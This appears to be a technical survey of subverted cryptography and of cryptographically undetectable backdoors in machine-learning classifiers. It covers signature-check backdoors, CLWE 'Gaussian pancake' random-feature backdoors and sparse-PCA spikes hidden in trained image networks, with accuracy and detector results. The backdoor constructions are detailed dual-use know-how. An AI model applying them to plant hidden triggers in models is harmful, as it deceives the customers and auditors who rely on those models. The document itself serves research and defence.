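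An online watchdog also reads the messages that users exchange in public. Suppose a signing program works properly except for one secret message, for which it returns the private key instead of a signature. An offline watchdog will almost certainly never test that message, but an online watchdog reads the program's reply when the attacker submits the message and detects that it isn't a valid signature.

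The online watchdog can't detect a leak hidden in a valid signature. Ateniese, Magri and Venturi (2015) showed that an attacker can undetectably subvert a broad class of randomised signature schemes, even those that use only one random bit. Schemes with only one valid signature per message resist every attack that meets a basic undetectability requirement, much as unique ciphertexts protect encryption schemes.

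Encryption is harder to supervise, because checking that a ciphertext decrypts to the right message requires the key. An omniscient watchdog, which also has the users' secrets, could catch a program that appends the key to the ciphertext of one secret message. Bellare and colleagues in effect assumed such a watchdog when they required every substituted program's ciphertexts to decrypt correctly. In practice, anyone who held all the users' keys would be an attractive target.

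### Rare secret inputs

If a program misbehaves on a fraction e of all inputs, t random tests catch it with probability

1 − (1 − e)^t.

If a program misbehaves on one in a million inputs (e = 1/1,000,000), a million tests catch it about 63% of the time, and 4.6 million tests catch it about 99% of the time. But if it misbehaves only on one secret 128-bit input, e is 2^−128, and no feasible number of tests gives a realistic chance of catching it.

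*Correcting Subverted Random Oracles* (Russell, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of what an attacker could do with a hash function that gives wrong outputs this rarely. In Bitcoin and similar systems, computers called miners compete to find an input whose hash is below a certain limit, and the winner adds the next block of payments. A rigged hash program could return 0 for every input that ends in a secret string z. The attacker would then win every round immediately, and everyone using the same program would accept the attacker's blocks.

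The other example is a login system that stores only the hash ρ of the administrator's password. Normally a thief who steals ρ still can't log in. A rigged hash program could return x whenever its input is a fixed string z followed by x. The thief then types z followed by ρ, the program returns ρ, and the system lets him in because the result matches the stored hash.

Random testing gives a much better guarantee if the attacker can't choose the inputs. Suppose a deterministic program computes keys from random strings and has passed 4.6 million tests on strings from the same source. The tester can be 99% confident that the program misbehaves on fewer than one string in a million. A user who generates one key faces the same small risk, because her string comes from that source too. The designs of Russell and colleagues therefore try to feed deterministic programs only random inputs.

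Pascal Bemmann, Rongmao Chen and Tibor Jager pointed out in 2021 that a watchdog can count as "efficient" even if it needs more computing time than the attacker, which can make its tests impractical. They designed a public-key encryption scheme that a watchdog can test in time that grows only linearly with the security parameter.

### Hashing the supplier's parameters

A supplier can also plant a backdoor in a system's public parameters. In their slides, Tang, Russell and colleagues (*Cliptography*) give the example of a one-way function whose public description includes some random padding. A rigged generator picks a function together with a secret that can reverse it, encrypts the secret, and puts the ciphertext in the padding. The padding looks random to everyone except the supplier, like the leading digits of a rigged RSA key.

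Russell and colleagues' remedy is a specification that requires the program to hash the supplier's value i and use h(i) as the parameter. If the original system is secure, any one backdoor can work for only a tiny fraction of the possible parameters. Otherwise an attacker could break an honest system by preparing a backdoor and hoping it fits. Since h(i) is in effect a random parameter, the supplier would have to try an infeasible number of values before finding one he can exploit.

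In Dual EC, the program would hash Q to get the point it uses, and nobody would know the number d for that point. Replacing Q alone would not have helped the Juniper intruder, who would also have had to change the code. Dodis and colleagues' impossibility result for fixed post-processing doesn't apply, because the hash changes the generator's input, not its output.

The method fails if weak parameters are common, because the supplier can then try values of i until one produces them, as a designer can with the seeds for elliptic curves.

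The attacker may also provide the hash function, so the watchdog takes the supplied parameter and compares the whole program, including its hash function, with the specification on random inputs. The proof treats the specified hash function as a random oracle, an idealised function that returns an independent random value for each new input. Real hash functions only approximate this, and some artificial schemes are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real hash function.

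### Splitting the random number generator

Hashing doesn't work directly on keys that need a special structure. The hash of an RSA public key, for example, is a number whose factors the owner doesn't know. Russell and colleagues therefore split key generation between two programs. The first outputs a random string, and the second hashes that string and computes the key pair from the result. The watchdog checks that the strings are unpredictable and compares the second program, which is deterministic, with its specification.

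The program that supplies the string can still use rejection sampling to choose a few bits of the public key. This leaks little if the owner generates only one key. But encryption programs run thousands of times and could leak a whole key this way.

*Generic Semantic Security against a Kleptographic Adversary*, by Russell, Tang and colleagues, extended the protection to public-key encryption in 2017 by splitting the random number generator as well. Two programs run separately and output r₀ and r₁, and the encryption program uses the hash h(r₀, r₁) as its randomness. Neither generator has access to the other's output, so neither can compute the hash and try again until the result suits an attacker.

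The watchdog still has to check both generators. If r₁ were predictable, the attacker could build the prediction into the first generator, which could then choose r₀ accordingly. The user also needs a trusted way to run the generators in isolation and connect the parts, which cryptographers call trusted amalgamation. Russell and colleagues suggest that a user with the source code could redirect its requests for random numbers to a separate program. This would also work for compiled code that requests randomness in a standard way.

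The user's message can still be a secret input that triggers a leak. To avoid this, the user can have the program encrypt a random string u, then send the ciphertext with m ⊕ u, where m is the message and ⊕ means exclusive-or. The program never receives m, but the user now has to trust whatever computes the exclusive-or.

### Repairing a rigged hash function

A user can also repair a hash function that misbehaves on rare inputs without finding those inputs. In the 2024 construction of Russell and colleagues, she waits until the attacker has supplied the hash program, and then publishes random numbers r₁ to r_ℓ. She replaces the hash of x with

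h₀(h₁(x ⊕ r₁) ⊕ h₂(x ⊕ r₂) ⊕ … ⊕ h_ℓ(x ⊕ r_ℓ)).

One program can compute all the functions h₀ to h_ℓ if she puts a different number in front of the input for each one.

A single inner term would not be enough. If h₁ returns a wrong output on 1011 and r₁ is 0110, the attacker enters 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101. He can also defeat two terms by making h₁ return a wrong output whenever the first half of its input matches a secret value, and h₂ whenever the second half does. Since he knows r₁ and r₂, he can choose one half of x to trigger h₁ and the other to trigger h₂. With 256-bit inputs, the same method defeats four terms using secrets of 64 bits each, which random tests would almost certainly miss.

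With many more terms, the attacker can't make all of them misbehave on the same x, and one honest term is enough to randomise the combination if the other terms don't depend on it. Proving this independence was the hard part, because a rigged program can compute one term from the honest hash values of others. The first version of the proof, from 2018, had gaps, which the 2024 paper fills. *Crooked Indifferentiability Revisited* (2021), by other researchers, examined the security definition.

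Russell and colleagues suggest putting the random numbers in the first block of a new blockchain, or having the administrator generate them when installing a login system. Every hash then takes ℓ + 1 evaluations, and the code that combines them must not be subverted. The researchers also report that a 2019 follow-up used a repaired hash function to build the first signature scheme that needs only an offline watchdog.

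### Reverse firewalls

A reverse firewall re-randomises the messages that a user's device sends, rather than trying to detect a subverted program. In *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls*, Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz (2015) require that the firewall not break the protocol when the device is working correctly. If the device has been subverted, the firewall must preserve the protocol's security and stop the device from leaking information.

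ElGamal encryption shows how this works. The recipient has a private key x and publishes y = g^x. To encrypt a message m, the sender's device picks a random k and sends

c1 = g^k, c2 = m × y^k.

The recipient computes c2/c1^x, which equals m. A rigged device could choose k so that the ciphertext leaks a secret, for example by rejection sampling.

The firewall picks its own random number r and replaces (c1, c2) with

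(c1 × g^r, c2 × y^r) = (g^(k+r), m × y^(k+r)).

This is an encryption of the same message with k + r in place of k. Since r is random, k + r is random too, no matter how the device chose k.

Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 23, with g = 4, x = 3 and y = 4^3 = 18. The device encrypts m = 2 with k = 7 and sends (8, 12). The firewall picks r = 5 and multiplies the 8 by 4^5 = 12 and the 12 by 18^5 = 3, which gives (4, 13). The recipient computes 13/4^3 = 2. The firewall does its step with only the public key y, so it can't read the message.

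The firewall also protects against a device that ignores the specification entirely. For example, the device might encrypt the message under the attacker's public key Y instead of y. After the firewall processes the ciphertext, the attacker's decryption gives m × (y/Y)^r, which looks random to him, so he learns nothing from the ciphertext. An honest recipient also gets nonsense, so she would notice the fault.

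The firewall does have to block numbers of the wrong kind, which in the example are non-squares modulo 23. Since g is a square, every honest c1 is also a square. A rigged device could send a non-square to signal a 1, and the number would still be a non-square after the firewall multiplied it by g^r.

### Messages that a firewall can't re-randomise

Because ElGamal is slow, people normally use it only to send the symmetric key that encrypts a longer file. *Message Transmission with Reverse Firewalls*, by Dodis, Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, explains why a firewall can't protect this combination. It can re-randomise the encrypted key, but the file stays encrypted under the symmetric key that the device chose, which the attacker may know. The firewall would have to switch the file's encryption to a different key without knowing either key. The paper proves that any symmetric cipher that allows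 this could also serve as public-key encryption, so it would be no faster.

In plain Diffie–Hellman, Bob's device receives Alice's number before it replies with g^b, so a subverted device can keep trying values of b until the shared key begins with a 0, for example. A firewall that changes Alice's number on the way doesn't prevent this, because Bob's device receives the changed number before it chooses b.

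Dodis and colleagues solve this by making Bob's device commit to g^b before it sees Alice's number. The firewall has to re-randomise this commitment too, so they use a scheme that allows it. Alice and Bob then share a key that neither device could influence. They can use it with a deterministic symmetric cipher that gives the devices no way to hide messages.

This protocol protects only against eavesdroppers. To stop attackers who alter messages, protocols usually have both sides sign everything they have sent and received, but the firewall's changes would invalidate those signatures. Dodis and colleagues found a value that identifies the key and stays valid after the firewall's changes, and the two sides sign that instead. The signatures must be unique (only one is valid for each value signed) so that they can't carry hidden messages. The complete protocol takes four rounds and a small,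 constant number of public-key operations.

Some protocols require the device to send the other party information that the device chooses. In a commitment scheme, for example, the sender fixes a message in advance and reveals it later. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz point out that a firewall cannot stop a rigged sender from leaking secrets to the receiver through that message without breaking the scheme. A device can also leak information through the timing of its messages, but a firewall can prevent this by forwarding them after a fixed delay.

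Many firewalls guarantee security only if the rigged device keeps performing its normal function, which Chakraborty, Dziembowski and Nielsen describe as the typical assumption in *Reverse Firewalls for Actively Secure MPCs*. This assumption covers most known attacks, including Dual EC and substituted encryption programs, but it still allows the device to misbehave on a rare secret input. A dishonest partner could send that input and read the leaked information from the reply. One of Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz's protocols prevents this with a firewall that randomises incoming as well as outgoing messages, so the partner can't deliver the secret input.

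### Samples from before the subversion

A user whose device was initially uncompromised can protect herself without a firewall. Marc Fischlin and Sogol Mazaheri introduced this idea, called self-guarding, in 2018. While the program is still uncompromised, the user has it encrypt some random messages and stores the results. Later, when she no longer trusts the program, she combines the stored results with its output.

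In the ElGamal example, suppose the honest program encrypted the random message 3 with k = 5, which gives (12, 9). An attacker then replaces the program. To send the message 2, the user asks the new program to encrypt 2/3, which is 16 modulo 23. If it uses k = 7, it returns (8, 4). She multiplies this by the stored ciphertext (12, 9) and sends (4, 13), the same ciphertext the firewall produced. The stored sample replaces the firewall, and the program never receives the real message.

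The user needs a different sample for each message. If she used one twice, an attacker could divide one ciphertext by the other, which would cancel the sample and expose the program's own choices. She also has to keep the samples where the new program can't read them.

Self-guarding is a suitable defense against attacks like the one on Juniper, in which an intruder changes a product that customers already use. It can't protect a device that its maker rigged at the factory.

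### Proofs without random oracles

Some recent designs avoid the random oracle. In 2023 Bemmann, Berndt and colleagues did this for authenticated encryption, but assumed that users generate their keys honestly. In 2024 Bemmann, Berndt and Chen did it for signatures, even when the attacker also supplies the key generation algorithm. Their design needs only an offline watchdog.

They start from a signature scheme that Leslie Lamport published in 1979. For each bit of the message, the signer picks two random strings, one for 0 and one for 1, applies a one-way function to each string, and publishes the results. To sign, she reveals the string that matches each bit. Anyone can apply the function to the revealed strings and compare the results with the published values.

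This scheme suits an offline watchdog because the signer applies the one-way function only to random strings, so random tests cover the inputs that matter. Verification is more exposed because a forger chooses the inputs. It therefore needs a trusted comparison, since a rigged one could accept anything that contains a secret string. Each Lamport key can sign only one message, so Bemmann, Berndt and Chen extend the scheme to many messages with a well-known construction. This construction also needs a hash function, which they protect with a trusted exclusive-or.

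No widely used product appears to have adopted the methods of Tang and colleagues or the four-round protocol of Dodis and colleagues. Tang and colleagues called their methods "immediately deployable" in their slides, and Dodis and colleagues wrote that people can and should use their protocol in the real world. The closest design in everyday use is the anti-exfiltration protocol in a few hardware wallets, in which the host computer acts as the firewall.

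### Whether the designs only move trust

All these designs rely on something the attacker didn't supply. A watchdog needs an honest implementation of the specification to compare with, which raises the question of why the user doesn't simply run that one. A firewall needs good random numbers, whose quality is hard to test. If an attacker knows the firewall's random value r, he can remove its effect from the ciphertext and recover whatever the device had hidden there.

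This objection is weaker against reverse firewalls. The firewall holds none of the user's secrets, and its job can be as simple as checking and multiplying two numbers. If the device is honest, a corrupted firewall is no worse than an attacker on the network, which a good protocol must withstand anyway. Plain ElGamal doesn't meet this standard, because a corrupted firewall could double the message by doubling c2. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz also require that users be able to chain several firewalls. The user is then safe if her device or any one of the firewalls is honest. Buying them from different makers helps only if no single agency can compromise all the makers.

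The answer is weaker for watchdogs. One laboratory can test a program for millions of users with a slow reference implementation that never handles their secrets, so the user has a reason not to run that implementation herself. But the guarantee also requires that the programs store nothing, that the generators can't communicate, and that the way they are connected hasn't been subverted. An exclusive-or is easy to write and check, but on an ordinary computer it runs on the same processor as the programs it must guard against. A user who distrusts the processor would have to put the parts on separate hardware.

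## The first provably undetectable backdoors in machine-learning models

A watchdog compares a program with its specification, but a machine-learning model has no such specification, because people train models for tasks whose rules they can't write down, such as recognising faces. A training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, until the model does well on a set of examples. Training takes expertise and a lot of computing power, so many organisations pay someone else to do it. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that the customer can't detect.

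### The loan classifier

Their example is a bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. The classifier approves or rejects loan applications based on the applicant's name, age, income and address and the amount requested. The bank tests the classifier on applications it withheld from training and finds it accurate.

That test covers ordinary applications but reveals almost nothing about rare ones. Snoogle could add a backdoor that would approve any application once a few details were changed, such as the last digits of the amount. It could then sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service.

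In the formal definition, a backdoor consists of two algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor replaces the honest training algorithm, Train, and returns a classifier and the attacker's key. Activate takes the key and any input x and returns an input x′ that the classifier puts in the opposite class from x. The definition also limits how far x′ may be from x.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester can distinguish the classifiers that Backdoor produces from those that Train produces, whatever the data. If Train produces accurate classifiers, Backdoor must too, so triggered inputs must be rare in ordinary data. Undetectability is relative to a particular Train, because a model that looks normal among the classifiers from one training algorithm might stand out among those from another.

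Ordinary classifiers also misclassify some slightly altered inputs, called adversarial examples. Anyone can look for these, but using a backdoor is supposed to require the key. Snoogle can also plant a backdoor when Train produces perfectly robust classifiers, which have no adversarial examples. The backdoored classifier has an adversarial example for every input, but no efficient tester can distinguish it from a robust one.

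### A classifier that checks signatures

The first construction works for any classifier with long enough inputs. It runs a check alongside the classifier and overrides the classifier's answer if the input passes the check.

A simple version without cryptography divides the input's bits into groups and checks whether the number of ones in each group matches a secret pattern of odd and even. With three groups and the pattern odd, even, odd, an input passes if the first and third groups contain an odd number of ones and the second an even number. One random input in eight passes, and Snoogle can make any input pass by flipping at most three bits. With 128 groups, a random input passes with probability 2^−128, and Snoogle needs at most 128 flips. But anyone who reads the pattern in the model can also use this backdoor, just as anyone who reads K out of the counter-based chip can predict its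 outputs.

Digital signatures solve this problem. Snoogle generates a key pair, puts the public key in the model and keeps the private key. The new classifier h̃ splits every input into a long part w, a single bit y and a string σ of the same length as a signature. If h is the original classifier, then

h̃(w, y, σ) = the class that y stands for, if σ is a valid signature on (w, y)

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

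To get a loan approved, Snoogle keeps w unchanged, sets y to "approve", signs w and y together, and replaces σ with the signature. If signatures are n bits long, this changes at most n + 1 bits.

A typical signature has 512 bits, which is far too long to fit in the last digits of a loan amount, so the bank's short form is not a very realistic target. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has plenty of room, because it consists of 150,528 numbers from 0 to 255. Snoogle could store 513 bits in the lowest binary digits of 513 of these numbers, changing each by at most 1.

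The two classifiers give different answers only if the input contains a valid signature. A tester who found such an input without the private key would have forged a signature, so if the signature scheme is secure, no efficient tester can find one. Reading the public key in the model doesn't help the tester, because signature schemes are designed to resist forgers who know it.

The signature backdoor is also non-replicable. Goldwasser and colleagues define this by comparing two outsiders who both have the full model. One of them can also ask Snoogle for triggered versions of as many inputs as she likes. The backdoor is non-replicable if this gives her at most a negligible advantage in finding a new adversarial example. The comparison is necessary because the original classifier may have adversarial examples of its own, which anyone might find.

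The proof starts by showing that any new adversarial example the first outsider finds must be a weakness of the original classifier, because producing a new triggered input would require forging a signature. The second outsider can find the same weaknesses without Snoogle's help by generating her own key pair, putting her public key into a copy of the model, and making the triggered inputs herself.

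The signature scheme must meet a slightly stricter requirement than usual. It must also be infeasible to find a second valid signature on a message Snoogle has already signed, since this would give a new triggered input. Bitcoin's ECDSA does not meet this requirement on its own, because whenever (r, s) is a valid signature on a message, so is (r, q − s).

An engineer who finds the check in the model still can't use the backdoor without the private key. A SETUP has the same property, and Goldwasser and colleagues mention Young and Yung's work as a forerunner of their own.

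Snoogle can make the signature check less conspicuous. A neural network consists of layers of simple units that combine the outputs of the previous layer, and it can carry out any computation that logic gates can. To keep the number of layers small, Snoogle can add a record of every verification step to the signature. The network then checks all the steps in parallel and combines the results, though the longer signature takes up more of the input. With certain lattice-based signatures, the check needs only four layers, so it adds no depth to a network that already has four. Goldwasser and colleagues don't claim that this would fool an inspector who has the weights.

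### Reversing every feature at once

The second construction is undetectable even to such an inspector, but it works only for a particular kind of model. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced the method, random Fourier features, in 2007. The model first computes a large number of features of the input x, each of the form

cos(2π(g·x + b)).

Here g is a list of random numbers from the standard normal distribution, one for each number in x, and g·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. The number b is chosen at random between 0 and 1. Training leaves g and b unchanged and only chooses a weight for each feature. The sign of the weighted sum of the features determines the class.

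A dishonest trainer picks a secret list k and draws each g so that g·k is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, 3.5 or −1.5. Activate then adds k to the input.

If a feature has g·k = 3.5 and an input gives g·x + b = 0.1, the feature's value is cos(2π × 0.1) = 0.809. Adding k to the input raises g·x + b from 0.1 to 3.6, and the value becomes cos(2π × 3.6) = −0.809. The cosine repeats each time g·x + b grows by 1, so the 3 in 3.5 has no effect and the remaining 0.5 reverses the sign.

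The same happens to all the other features, so a weighted sum of 2.4 becomes −2.4 and the classifier gives the opposite answer. This works whatever the weights are, even with a training method designed to make classifiers robust.

In practice g·k is not exactly a half-integer. With g·k = 3.51, the feature in the example would change to −0.771 instead of −0.809. The proof therefore assumes that the weighted sum is never too close to zero, so that small errors can't change its sign.

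This model consists of cosines and weights, like an honest one, and contains no check that an engineer could find. The two models differ only in the distribution of the g's.

### Continuous Learning With Errors

A tester who knew k could compute g·k for each feature and see that all the results are close to half-integers. Goldwasser and colleagues need an assumption to show that a tester without k notices nothing.

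Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, introduced the problem on which this assumption rests. It is a variant of Learning With Errors (LWE), the problem that protects the private key in ML-KEM. In Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), a tester receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of d numbers from the standard normal distribution. Either z is an unrelated random number between 0 and 1, or

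z = y·k + e mod 1,

where k is a secret list, the same for every pair, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point. The tester has to decide which kind of pairs she has.

To get the g's for the backdoor, the trainer in effect generates pairs of the second kind and keeps only the lists y for which z is close to 0.5. As points in d dimensions, these lists form a round cloud in almost every direction, but along the direction of k they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers. Researchers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes" because of these layers.

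The layers are visible only along directions very close to that of the key k. The key has length 2√d, which is 20 for d = 100, so the layers are 0.05 standard deviations apart. They blur together completely when viewed along a direction three degrees off. In 100 dimensions, a random direction has a probability below 10^−120 of being within three degrees of k.

Trying directions at random is hopeless, but a better method might exist. Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would lead to an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice. Most cryptographers believe no such quantum algorithm exists. Bruna and colleagues pointed out that solving CLWE is therefore also a new possible approach to attacking lattice problems. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) then showed, without relying on quantum algorithms, that anyone who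 can solve CLWE can also solve ordinary LWE.

Auditors already had methods that searched for backdoors by looking for unusual directions in a model's data. Such a method can't work here unless it also breaks lattice cryptography. According to *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024), researchers have also built public-key encryption schemes from Gaussian pancakes. This fits Dodis and colleagues' result that a backdoored random number generator requires public-key cryptography.

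The trainer can limit the change to a few entries of the input by making k zero everywhere else. The g's then need layers only in those few dimensions and are ordinary random numbers in the rest. But the proof of hardness depends on the number of nonzero entries, not on the full length of the input, so making the change less visible this way also makes the protection less certain.

### Tampered random numbers

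The trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and changes only the random numbers. An auditor who checks the data for planted examples and the code for extra instructions finds nothing wrong. Even if the bank demanded a cryptographic proof that Snoogle ran the right program on the right data, the proof would not rule out the backdoor unless it also covered where the random numbers came from.

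Publishing the random numbers doesn't help, because nobody can efficiently tell them from honestly generated ones. The bank would be safer supplying the random numbers itself, but that is difficult if it hired Snoogle because it doesn't know how to train a model.

The construction covers only networks with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), and that layer has to keep its random starting values. Most networks in practice have many layers, and training changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues outline a similar backdoor, based on a problem called sparse PCA, for another type of network with one hidden layer. Whether this kind of backdoor survives further training, or a user who adds noise to the inputs, is a separate question.

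Anyone who sees a single input before and after the change can also recover k and use it to prove that the trainer cheated. In an honestly trained model, g·k would fall within 0.001 of a half-integer for only about one feature in 500, whereas in the backdoored model it could for nearly all of them. The bank normally sees only the altered application, but it could recover k if the applicant had already submitted the original. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training algorithm can be both non-replicable and undetectable to someone who has the weights.

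### Outsiders who do better without the key

An undetectable backdoor is of little use to an attacker if everyone else can do the same thing without it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, measure the attacker's advantage as backdoor strength. They study another kind of adversarial example, in which two different inputs produce almost the same output. The strength is the smallest difference between outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest difference that the key holder ever gets. A strength above one means that the key holder always gets a smaller difference than any efficient outsider can. If outsiders can't get below 0.1 and the key holder always gets 0.001 or less, the strength is 100.

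The natural measure for the CLWE backdoor is how far an input must move to change its class. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the backdoor's strength is less than one, so outsiders can efficiently change the class with a smaller move than the key holder uses. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing this out.

The formula for the features shows why the objection is right. Moving x by a distance r in a random direction changes g·x by about r, and the cosine repeats each time g·x changes by 1. The correlation between a feature's old and new values is e^(−2π²r²) on average, which is below 1% for r = 0.5. After such a move, the weighted sum has a roughly random sign, so the class changes about half the time. An outsider who can run the model therefore needs only a few random moves of length 0.5 to change the class. A secret key that changes 100 entries has length 20, so it moves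 x 40 times as far.

Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their key is much shorter than the changes that produce natural adversarial examples, whose length they put at about √d for inputs with d entries. But the results they cite for this figure show that adversarial examples exist within roughly that distance, and don't rule out much closer ones.

The key still has some value because it works on nearly every input at the first attempt and its user doesn't need access to the model. A loan applicant usually can't try ten versions of an application on the bank's classifier. But this advantage is much smaller than the original result suggests, and a bank that used such a classifier would have a serious problem even if Snoogle were honest.

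The objection doesn't apply to the signature backdoor in the same way. If the original classifier is robust, outsiders can't find adversarial examples for the backdoored one either, but Snoogle can produce them for any input.

### An implementation in ordinary Python

Goldwasser and colleagues described their construction only as algorithms and proofs. In September 2026 Collins and colleagues published a working version of the CLWE backdoor that uses only numpy and scipy, two free Python libraries for scientific computing.

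The hard part was drawing the g's, which can be done in two ways. The first method draws ordinary random lists and keeps those for which g·k, plus a small error, is close enough to a half-integer. With a tolerance of 0.1, it discards about four lists in five. The second method uses the exact formula for the distribution to pick a layer at random, with the right probability for each, and then picks a point within that layer, so it discards nothing.

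Their main test used inputs of 64 numbers, a key that changes ten of them, and 1,200 features. The backdoored model classified 68.8% of ordinary inputs correctly, and a clean model 68.4%. Adding the key changed the class of 86.9% of inputs, although under the theorem it should change all of them. The program had set the tolerance to 0.1, the loosest value allowed, and the errors in 1,200 features added up. At a tolerance of 0.001, the key worked on 99.8% of inputs with the first method and 99.9% with the second.

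Collins and colleagues also tried a random fake key, which changed the class of about 49% of inputs. They present this as evidence that the backdoor responds only to the real key. The result also supports the objection of Bogdanov and colleagues, because an outsider can change the class of a typical input with about two random guesses. If the guesses are independent, at least one of ten will succeed more than 99% of the time.

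They looked for signs of the backdoor by comparing backdoored and clean models with six statistical tests. Three tests examined the numbers in the g's, such as whether they followed a normal distribution. The other three compared the models' behaviour, such as how often each predicted a given class. None of the tests found a significant difference at the usual 5% level.

This is weak evidence that the backdoor is hard to detect. Becker's hardware Trojan also passed a suite of general tests, although a test designed for it would have caught it. To check whether their tests were too insensitive, Collins and colleagues ran them on two clean models and again found no differences. That shows the tests don't produce false positives, but they would have to be run on a model with a cruder backdoor to show that they can detect anything.

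They also repeated the tests with keys that changed 5 to 40 entries of an input, on inputs with up to 128 entries, because they expected keys that changed more entries to be easier to detect. They found no such trend. The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues gives no reason to expect one, since its guarantee gets stronger as the key changes more entries.

The backdoor's undetectability depends on the link between CLWE and lattice problems, but Collins and colleagues did not reproduce that link. They also did not retrain the model, add noise to its inputs, or test it against someone who chooses each query based on earlier answers. They conclude that anyone with ordinary scientific programming skills could plant the backdoor, and their code supports this.

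They also warn that they chose the sizes for convenience and that their results don't show that these sizes are secure. An ordinary computer can quickly solve lattice problems in 40 dimensions, so a tester who used lattice algorithms instead of general statistics might well be able to recover the keys in these models.

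## Undetectable backdoors in deep networks and language models

The backdoor that Collins and colleagues implemented works only in a network with one hidden layer of random features. Most people use networks with many trained layers, often downloaded from sites such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model.

The signature backdoor works with any classifier, so it carries over to these networks easily. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) attached one to image classifiers, hiding the message and signature in the lowest bits of certain pixels. But anyone who has the full model can still find the added signature check, and hiding a backdoor from someone with that access is much harder.

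### A spike along a sparse direction

Several attempts build on Goldwasser and colleagues' second white-box construction from 2022, which is based on sparse PCA. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most, and sparse PCA restricts these to directions with only a few nonzero entries.

In the version relevant here, a tester receives t lists of d random numbers and must tell which of two distributions produced them. Either all the numbers are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, or the lists have variance 1 + θ instead of 1 along a secret direction v, which has length 1 and only k nonzero entries.

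A tester who knew v could measure the variance along it. Without v, she could try every choice of which entries are nonzero, but for d = 512 and k = 22 there are about 2^127 choices. Faster methods exist for strong spikes, but researchers believe that no efficient method works when k is at most about √d and θ is well below k√(log d / t).

This belief is based on the apparent difficulty of another problem, called planted clique. In a random graph, a coin flip decides whether each pair of n points is connected. The tester must distinguish this graph from one where somebody has picked k points and connected them all to each other. This seems infeasible when k is well below √n.

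The 2022 network classifies an input x by checking whether the average of its ReLU features, max(0, g·x), exceeds a threshold. An honest trainer draws each weight vector g from the standard normal distribution. A dishonest trainer draws them with extra variance along a secret direction v, and activates the backdoor by adding a multiple of v to the input.

Suppose x has length 10 and is at right angles to v. The average feature is about 0.4 × 10 = 4.0 in either network. Adding 10v raises it to about 0.4 × √(100 + 100) = 5.6 in the honest network. In a backdoored network with θ = 3, the variance along v is 4, so the average rises to about 0.4 × √(100 + 400) = 8.9. With a threshold of 7, only the backdoored network changes its output.

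*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network trained only by tuning one threshold can't generalise well, and that nobody had tested whether the construction was useful in practice.

### Hiding the spike in a trained network

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, adapted the idea to trained image classifiers. These consist of an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, followed by fully connected layers, in which every unit uses all the outputs of the layer before. The attacker leaves the encoder alone and proceeds as follows:

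1. He picks a few of the encoder's outputs at random and searches for a faint pattern that raises them when added to any image. The pattern changes each pixel by at most 24 on a scale of 0 to 255. The average rise gives the first secret direction, s.
2. In the next layer, he chooses a small set of units and changes each one's weights from w to w + η + ξs, where η is a list of random numbers and ξ is a single random number.
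3. When the pattern is present, the units with the largest positive ξ respond most strongly. They define the secret direction for the following layer, where he repeats step 2.
4. In the last layer, he gives the largest ξ to the class he wants the model to choose.

The noise η is needed only for the proof, which compares the backdoored model with a reference model whose weights are w + η. After subtracting w and rescaling, a tester has ordinary random numbers from the reference model and random numbers with a spike along s from the backdoored one. If she could tell the two models apart, she could win the sparse PCA game by adding the lists she receives to w and testing the resulting model. For several layers, the proof changes one layer at a time and adds up the tester's advantages.

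This guarantee is weaker than the one for the lattice-based backdoor. The tester's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, but it need not shrink fast enough to be negligible, partly because some algorithms solve sparse PCA faster than exhaustive search.

Choudhary and colleagues tested three kinds of network on three image datasets: CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign). The figures are averages over ten runs.

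| Images | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | Vision Transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
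| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | Vision Transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

Choudhary and colleagues also ran three published detectors on ten backdoored and ten reference models of each kind. The detectors' average advantage was 0.12, which the researchers describe as close to the 0 expected from guessing. Guessing would actually give more than 0, because they take the absolute value of each difference in flagging rates and have only ten models per group. A detector that flagged 30% of models at random would average about 0.16. The detectors therefore did no better than chance overall, but one, FeatureRE, flagged either all the models or none in most settings, so its failure is weak evidence that this backdoor is hard to detect.

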